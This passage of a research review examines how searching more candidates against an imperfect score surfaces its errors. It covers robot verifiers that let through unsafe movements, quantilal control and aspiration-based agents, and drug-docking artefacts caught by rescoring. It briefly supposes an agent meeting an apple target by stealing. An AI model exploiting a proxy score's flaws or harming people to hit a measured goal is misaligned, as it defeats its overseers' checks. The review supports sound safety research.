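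In some groups of tasks, however, results got worse as N grew. With the over-responsive arm, safe completion of the hardest human-safety tasks fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Safe completion also fell, from 77% to 64%, when each case had 18 attempts instead of ten. In a task of handing over a can of soda, with noise in the object positions, completion fell from five attempts in ten at N = 5 to one in ten at N = 75.

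Khattar and colleagues chose these groups after seeing the results, so they are illustrations rather than independent confirmation. In the human-safety group, the verifier's average score also fell between N = 30 and N = 75, whereas the proxy score usually rises as the true value falls. That pattern is clearer in a task of placing a frying pan, where the verifier's score for the chosen movements rose from 0.119 to 0.196 between N = 5 and N = 75, while an accurate simulator's score for them fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot hardly ever completed this task with the faulty verifier, so there was no early success to lose.

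A separate analysis of single decisions gives better evidence about safety. For the noisy verifier, the researchers took saved decisions from 40 of the cases, discarded the movements that the verifier predicted would violate a safety rule, and picked the remaining movement with the highest task score. That movement was actually unsafe in 95 decisions when there were five candidates and in 161 when there were 75. Searching more candidates turned up more of the filter's mistakes, as in the language-model experiments of Wachi and colleagues.

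Nobody tested trimming here, but the earlier formula for returning the runner-up can be applied to these saved decisions. It implies about 25 fewer unsafe picks, a reduction of roughly a fifth, averaged over searches of five to 75 candidates. Some of that reduction would come from decisions where no second candidate looked safe and the robot did nothing. The estimate also covers only the situations in the saved records, and a robot that always took the runner-up would reach different situations.

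Errors can also recur within one attempt. With 75 candidates, roughly 1% of the noisy verifier's decisions led to an unsafe pick of this kind. An average attempt had about 33 decisions, so if these errors were independent, more than a quarter of attempts would contain at least one. The observed violation rate under this error was just under 10%, which suggests that the errors cluster in some attempts. For all three types of error, the number of attempts with at least two unsafe picks rose with N.

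### Why soft selection helped only modestly

Khattar and colleagues also tried soft selection, as in the language-model studies, with a parameter β that set how strongly it favoured high scores. The table gives the results at N = 75, with the β they highlight for each error.

| Verifier error | Safe completion, best-of-75 | Safe completion, soft selection | Violations, best-of-75 | Violations, soft selection |
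|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy object positions (β = 2) | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm too weak (β = 16) | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm too strong (β = 8) | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |

Each figure comes from 600 attempts, so a difference of about six points in safe completion could be due to chance, and none of these gains over best-of-75 is certain. The researchers also compared the values of β on the same attempts they report, which inflates the results for the best values. No single value of β was best for both safety and completion under every error.

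Soft selection is limited in this setting because the unsafe movements that get past the verifier are those it predicts to be safe and scores highly. Any rule that relies only on the verifier's predictions will still favour these movements, even if it chooses them less often than best-of-N does. A top cut excludes the highest-scoring ones, but it can't distinguish unsafe movements from safe ones below the cut.

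In two rows, soft selection with a faulty verifier did slightly better than the 49.8% that best-of-75 reached with an accurate one. This may be chance, or it may be because even the accurate verifier looked only five steps ahead, so its score was still a proxy for finishing the task safely.

A second remedy changed the weights on safety and progress to suit each type of error. It worked well on the hardest human-safety tasks with the over-responsive arm but not in general. With the arm that responded too weakly, safe completion fell from 54.2% to 48.8%. With noisy object positions, the fitting procedure gave the safety score a weight of zero, and violations rose slightly.

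### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, extended quantilization to multi-step tasks in 2018 without treating each step as a separate choice. Her version applies to a Markov decision process, a model in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each state s has a known reward R(s) and an unknown, non-negative penalty P(s). The designer trusts a reference policy σ, such as an imitation of human behaviour, to incur an average penalty of at most 1.

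Let Z_π(s) be the share of time that a policy π spends in state s, with later time counting for less. The harshest penalty that fits the assumption falls entirely on the state where Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s) is largest. A penalty of 1/Z_σ(s) in that state averages 1 under the reference policy, but Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s) under π. The policy with the best worst case therefore maximizes

average reward − η · max_s [Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s)],

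where η sets how much the unknown penalty matters. If the reference policy spends 1% of its time next to a person and the new policy spends 5%, the second term is at least 5η. Kosoy calls the policy that maximizes this expression *quantilal*.

The average penalty is guaranteed to be at most the largest of these ratios, however many steps the task has. This bound avoids the factor of 10^100 because penalties attach to states and add up over time, and because the calculation accounts for how each action affects later states. The best policy may need to choose actions at random, but with the usual geometric discounting of later rewards it doesn't need to remember the past. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) shows that a computer can find such a policy exactly in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

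This worst-case approach only limits how much more time the agent spends in any state. As in the single-choice case, it gives no reason to exclude the highest-reward states.

The calculation requires complete knowledge of the rewards and transition probabilities. Kosoy left it to later work to handle environments that the agent has to learn about or can observe only partly. The calculation also assumes that harm depends only on the current state. If harm depends on the order of past actions, the state has to include a record of them. With a complete record, each state corresponds to a single history, so the agent has to stay close to the reference policy over whole histories. The guarantee still holds, but the agent may be able to do little that the reference policy wouldn't.

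### Aiming at a target instead of the top

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and his collaborators give the agent a different kind of goal, a particular amount of something that the user asks for and the agent has no reason to exceed. *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* describes the simplest version, in which the agent makes the expected total of one measured quantity equal to a target, called its aspiration.

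An agent could hit a target on average by choosing at random, with the right probabilities, between the policy that maximizes the quantity and the one that minimizes it. In the post's example, an agent asked to restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature might then cause either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect. The proposed algorithm instead works step by step.

1. Before starting, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach from each state and after each action.
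2. At each step, it gives every available action a target of its own, as close to the current target as that action's range allows.
3. It picks one action whose target is at or below the current one and another whose target is at or above it. It then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the current target.
4. Once it sees the next state, it sets the new target at the same relative position within that state's range.

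In the post's example, an agent shopping for apples can buy one or two packs of three. Taking public transport gets it to the market two times in three, so the expected number of apples from that action is between two and four. A target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way up this range. If the agent reaches the market, its new target is a quarter of the way from three to six, or 3.75. It meets this target on average by buying one pack with probability 3/4 and two packs with probability 1/4. Including failed trips, the average is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5 apples, which matches the original target.

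The proof works backwards from the last step and shows that every step preserves the expected total. Moderate steps therefore can't add up to an extreme average the way they did in the model with 99th-percentile actions. The guarantee requires a correct model of the environment, a target within the initial range, and a finite task that never returns to an earlier state.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. The user specifies an acceptable region instead of a single number, such as ten apples or oranges in total for at most one euro each. Many different policies usually meet such a goal, and Dima and colleagues propose using this freedom for safety. For example, the agent could prefer actions that resemble a default policy, or avoid states from which it could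 make the future highly unpredictable. They advise against fully minimizing any of these measures, since extreme optimization of a safety measure could also go wrong. Instead, they suggest that the agent choose at random, with a preference for actions that look safer.

Neither paper's method limits harm that the measured quantities leave out. For example, an agent can meet a target of 2.5 apples by stealing them. A quantilizer limits unknown harm relative to a trusted base policy, but the basic aspiration algorithm has no such policy. The algorithm can also still produce extreme behavior, because an agent that takes an action whose whole range lies below its target tries to get as much as possible from then on. The guarantee concerns the average, so a single run may miss the target by a wide margin.

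Learning such behaviour without a model of the environment has proved difficult. In *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, Dumas and Heitzig (2023) reported promising early results on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among a few options with uncertain payoffs, but their methods fell short in more complex settings. Dima and colleagues later reported preliminary experiments suggesting that learning can work when there is only one quantity to control. They described their safety measures in detail but reported no experiments on whether these reduce harm.

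## Laboratory tests of top-ranked molecules

The language-model experiments ranked at most tens of thousands of answers to one prompt. Chemists looking for new drugs rank hundreds of millions or billions of molecules by an imperfect score, then make and test some of them. In a few searches, they deliberately tested molecules from many levels of the ranking. The hit rates at those levels form a measured value curve that extends far beyond the 99th percentile.

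The score comes from a procedure called docking. A program takes the three-dimensional structure of a protein and tries to fit each molecule into a pocket on it, in thousands of positions and hundreds of shapes. It estimates how strongly the molecule would bind, in kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), where a more negative number means stronger binding. Docking takes about a second per molecule. Most of the molecules have never been made, but a supplier can usually make one from stock ingredients in a few weeks. Chemists then test whether it binds and count it as a hit if it does.

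A failure here is a molecule that doesn't bind, which wastes time and money but harms nobody. These tests don't show whether the molecules that do bind are safe, so the hit rates don't measure how common dangerous outputs are at the top of any ranking. They do show how the errors of a quickly computed score can be spread over a very long list, and how that changes as the list grows. Nobody designed the molecules in a supplier's catalogue to get high docking scores, so any that score well because of a flaw in the score do so by chance. A generator trained to score well might produce such outputs more often.

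### Hit rates from top to bottom

In 2019, Brian Shoichet's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, and its collaborators docked 138 million molecules against the D4 dopamine receptor, a protein on the surface of nerve cells. They divided the docking scores into 12 bands and tested 549 molecules, at least 35 from each band. A molecule counted as a hit if, at 10 micromolar, it displaced more than half of a compound known to bind to the receptor.

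| Docking score (kcal/mol) | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| −65 or better | 22–26% |
| Around −54 | 12% |
| −43 and the two bands below | 0% |

The hit rate levels off at the best scores but doesn't clearly fall. The best-scoring band contained 47 tested molecules, so its hit rate has a standard error of about six percentage points. A modest decline could therefore have gone unnoticed, though a collapse would have been obvious.

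Discarding the top 1% of this list would have been a serious mistake. About two million molecules, or 1.4% of the library, scored −49.4 or better. If these were removed, only about one in 20 of the best remaining molecules would bind, based on the curve the researchers fitted to their results, compared with one in four at the top of the full list.

The researchers also compared molecules chosen by eye with molecules chosen by score alone, both from the top 1,000 groups of similar molecules. The people choosing by eye avoided molecules that the program had bent into implausible shapes. About 24% of the molecules bound in both cases, so weeding out suspicious ones did nothing for the hit rate. (It may have helped with strength. Of the hits chosen by eye, 44% bound at concentrations below one micromolar, compared with 27% of those chosen by score.)

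Alon, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Structures of the σ2 receptor enable docking for bioactive ligand discovery*, repeated the experiment on the sigma-2 receptor, a possible drug target for pain and psychiatric illness. They docked 490 million molecules and tested 484, including some with mediocre and poor scores. Of these, 127 bound at concentrations below one micromolar. The hit rate fell smoothly as scores got worse, with no dip among the top-scoring molecules.

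Later searches of larger libraries support the same conclusion. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, published in 2026, compares a search of 2.6 billion molecules with one of seven million. Hit rates rose as scores improved, and the larger library gave better scores and stronger binders. However, the smaller search tested only 34 molecules, which the researchers admit was too few for a firm comparison.

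The largest set of tests was on AmpC β-lactamase, an enzyme that lets bacteria resist antibiotics. After an early search of 99 million molecules, chemists tested 44 and found that five inhibited the enzyme. In *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening*, Liu, Mailhot and colleagues searched 1.7 billion molecules for the same enzyme and tested more than 1,400. The newsletter medchemash, in *virtual screening validated*, takes the comparison as confirmation that larger libraries yield more and better hits.

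These studies overlap heavily in their researchers and methods. Shoichet's laboratory took part in the D4, sigma-2 and AmpC work, and used versions of the DOCK program. The hit rates aren't comparable between proteins, because each study set its own standard for a hit. But a designer would have found no reason in any of these studies to discard the top 1%.

### Artefacts at the extreme top

A scoring fault can affect too few molecules to show up in the hit rate for a whole band of scores. In *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* (2023), Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet looked for such a fault by docking up to 1.7 billion molecules against three receptors and drawing random subsets of different sizes from the results. Among the top 5,000 molecules, scores improved by a roughly constant amount each time the library grew tenfold, but the single best score improved faster.

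When Lyu and colleagues inspected these top scorers, they found artefacts, their term for molecules that score well because of errors in the scoring. For the D4 receptor, the program had twisted molecules into shapes that would take too much energy to hold. For the sigma-2 receptor, it had underestimated the energy needed to strip away the surrounding water before binding. It had also scored some molecules as the wrong tautomer, a version of the molecule with a hydrogen atom in a different place. In the sigma-2 search of 1.3 billion molecules, over 98% of the top 100 were wrong tautomers, while artefacts almost disappeared beyond the top 100,000.

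This is consistent with the smooth hit-rate curve that Alon and colleagues measured. Their library was less than half as large, and testing a few dozen molecules from each band would probably miss a fault confined to the top few hundred. However, Lyu and colleagues identified the artefacts by inspecting structures rather than by testing whether those molecules bind.

If chemists test the same number of molecules from a larger library, more of those they test can be artefacts, even if the scoring is no worse. Lyu and colleagues suppose that one molecule in 100,000 is an artefact and that artefacts rank above everything else. A library of one million then contains ten artefacts, which make up 10% of the top 100. A library of one billion contains 10,000, so all of the top 100 are artefacts.

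They got a similar result from simulations in which artefacts tended to score well but did not always do so. Ordinary molecules' scores followed a normal distribution, and artefacts' scores followed either a uniform distribution or one designed to model extreme values. In both versions, artefacts came to dominate the top of the list as the library grew.

Trimming is meant for this situation. Chemists can discard the top scorers because, in a library of a billion molecules, the next million or so may have almost the same scores and bind about as often. In the sigma-2 search, discarding the top 100,000 would have removed nearly all the artefacts and only 0.008% of the library. A 1% cut would have discarded 13 million molecules, 130 times as many as necessary, probably including most of the best binders.

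The example also shows why a cut should be a percentage instead of a fixed number. If one molecule in 100,000 is an artefact and the artefacts score highest, removing them all means discarding the top 0.001%. That is ten molecules in a library of one million and 10,000 in a library of one billion, so a rule that discards only the top ten would leave almost all the artefacts in the larger library.

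### Spreading the choice over the ranks

Lyu and colleagues suggest spreading the tests over a range of high ranks rather than discarding the top outright. For example, a lab could test 20 molecules from each of five groups: ranks 1 to 100, 101 to 1,000, 1,001 to 10,000, 10,001 to 100,000 and 100,001 to one million. In their simulations of large libraries, this reduced the share of artefacts among the 100 tested molecules from 100% to between 25% and 50%.

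Applying several rules to the example with a billion molecules, where artefacts fill the first 10,000 ranks, shows what the spreading buys:

| How chemists choose 100 molecules | Artefacts among them |
|---|---|
| Take the top 100 | 100 |
| Discard the top 1,000 and take the next 100 | 100 |
| Take 20 from each of the five groups | 60 |
| Discard the top 10,000 and take the next 100 | 0 |

Discarding the top-ranked molecules works only if the cut is deep enough to remove the artefacts. Spreading the tests across the ranking always includes some good candidates, even if chemists don't know how far down the artefacts go. The results also help them find out, because if no molecules from the first three groups bind but some from the last two do, they know where to look next time.

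This approach suits chemists because an artefact wastes only one test. It would be a poor choice for a system whose failures are dangerous, because it deliberately includes outputs from the most suspect part of the ranking. Such a system could still use it during testing, if people can safely examine the sampled outputs before anyone acts on them.

Neither a cut nor spreading deals with ordinary scoring errors. Lyu and colleagues distinguish artefacts, which are rare and concentrated at the top of the ranking, from the many molecules that score somewhat too well because the calculation is approximate. These molecules are spread more evenly over the ranks, so moving down the list doesn't avoid them, and they may well be the larger problem in a typical search. Even at the best D4 scores, about three in four molecules failed to bind.

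Lyu and colleagues doubt that correcting the scoring program instead would work in general. Each protein may expose different flaws, and the test sets that chemists use before a large search are too small to contain the rare molecules that reveal them.

### Rescoring with a different method

Lyu and colleagues also mentioned rescoring the top molecules with another program, which might have its own flaws but probably not the same ones. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024), to which Shoichet's laboratory also contributed, tested this idea. The second score serves the same purpose as the separate danger score discussed earlier. It flags suspect molecules individually, so chemists can keep the others no matter how high they rank.

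The main rescoring method, FACTS, uses a different approximation for the effect of the surrounding water. Practical Fragments' *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024), a blog post about the work, reports that the researchers plotted each molecule's docking score against its FACTS score. Most of the true inhibitors of AmpC clustered together. Of the 268 tested molecules outside the cluster, 262 were inactive even at the high concentration of 200 micromolar.

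That left six active molecules, about 2% of those the method would have rejected. The researchers then applied FACTS to the results of other searches, where it flagged between 7% and 19% of the top-scoring molecules. It flagged no strong binders for six proteins and one strong binder for each of three others.

These checks all used molecules that chemists had already tested. The researchers also tested 128 very high-scoring AmpC molecules that nobody had tried before. FACTS had flagged 39 of them as likely artefacts and passed the other 89 as plausible. None of the 39 detectably inhibited the enzyme, while 51 of the 89 (57%) did. If the flags had been unrelated to inhibition, the chance of all 51 inhibitors being in the plausible group would have been far below one in a billion.

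The test was less demanding in another respect, since a molecule counted as active if it inhibited the enzyme at 200 micromolar. Only 19 of the 51 had an inhibition constant below 50 micromolar. Tests on AmpC are also prone to false positives from molecules that clump together. The researchers checked the ten strongest inhibitors for clumping and detected it in only one.

### What a blind discard would have cost

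If the chemists had discarded all 128 top-ranked molecules untested, they would have avoided testing 77 inactive molecules but lost 51 inhibitors, including the 19 stronger ones.

| Choice | Molecules tested | Inhibitors found | Failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test all 128 | 128 | 51 | 77 |
| Test only the 89 that FACTS passed | 89 | 51 | 38 |
| Discard all 128 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rescoring avoided about half of the failed tests and lost no inhibitors. With only 39 flagged molecules, the true share of inhibitors among such molecules could be as high as about 7%, which is still much less than the 40% that a blind discard throws away.

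The researchers chose a mixture of flagged and plausible molecules, so the 128 are not a random sample of the top of the list. If FACTS had flagged between 7% and 19% of them, as in the other searches, and the success rates had stayed the same, a blind discard would have lost between 59 and 68 inhibitors.

The effect of losing the 51 inhibitors depends on what the chemists would test instead. If the next 128 molecules on the list contained no artefacts and otherwise resembled the 89 plausible ones, they would yield about 73 inhibitors, more than the discard lost. If they had the same mixture as before, they would yield 51 again. If the cut were so deep that only 5% of the replacements bound, as at the 1.4% mark on the D4 list, they would yield about six.

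So discarding the top-ranked molecules yields more inhibitors here only if more than 40% of the replacements are inhibitors. For a system that needs just one good output, the number of inhibitors discarded matters even less, provided the remaining ones are as good. Rescoring still has the advantage that it doesn't require knowing how far down the ranking the artefacts extend.

Discarding a round percentage of the library from the top of the ranking would remove far more than these 128 molecules. According to *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, researchers typically concentrate on the top 0.01% or 0.001% of a docked library, or less. In a library of 1.7 billion, that is 170,000 or 17,000 molecules. Discarding the top 1% would remove 17 million, including every molecule they would normally consider.

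### How far rescoring can be trusted

The choice of second method matters. The researchers compared FACTS with two slower methods on the same 128 molecules. One of them, absolute binding free energy perturbation, simulates binding in much more detail.

| Method | Artefacts caught, of 39 | True inhibitors wrongly flagged, of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS | 39 | 0 |
| Free energy perturbation | 37 | 0 |
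| GBMV, another model of the surrounding water | 24 at best | 9 |

The comparison favors FACTS, because the 39 molecules are the ones FACTS had flagged. It does show that a method requiring more computation isn't always a better filter. GBMV requires more than FACTS, yet with it the chemists would have missed nearly a fifth of the inhibitors.

*On the Difficulty to Rescore Hits from Ultralarge Docking Screens* (2025) reports a wider comparison of methods, ranging from simple formulas and machine learning to quantum mechanics. The most sophisticated methods usually did best, but none reliably separated known binders from inactive molecules across all the proteins tested.

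The two results are compatible. FACTS caught gross scoring errors, where the two methods disagreed sharply about the same molecule. Telling binders from inactive molecules in general also requires correcting ordinary scoring errors, and FACTS didn't do that either, since it passed 38 molecules that turned out to be inactive. Still, the 2025 result is a good reason not to assume that any second score will work, and the AmpC researchers acknowledge that they had tried their approach only with DOCK.

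AlphaFold 3, a newer machine-learning program, predicts the joint structure of a protein and a molecule and gives the prediction a confidence score. On the molecules that chemists had tested against AmpC, D4 and sigma-2, this score separated binders from false positives less well than the original docking scores did. Boltz-2, another newer machine-learning program, predicts binding strength directly and did better than AlphaFold 3. Its predictions and the docking scores seem to carry partly independent information, so combining them may help.

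Any filter will also face more artefacts as searches get longer. According to the AmpC study, there may be hundreds of thousands once libraries reach trillions of molecules. A second method that caught 99% of them would still let thousands through. Chemists usually test a few hundred molecules at most, so artefacts that get past both methods could again fill the whole list of molecules to test.
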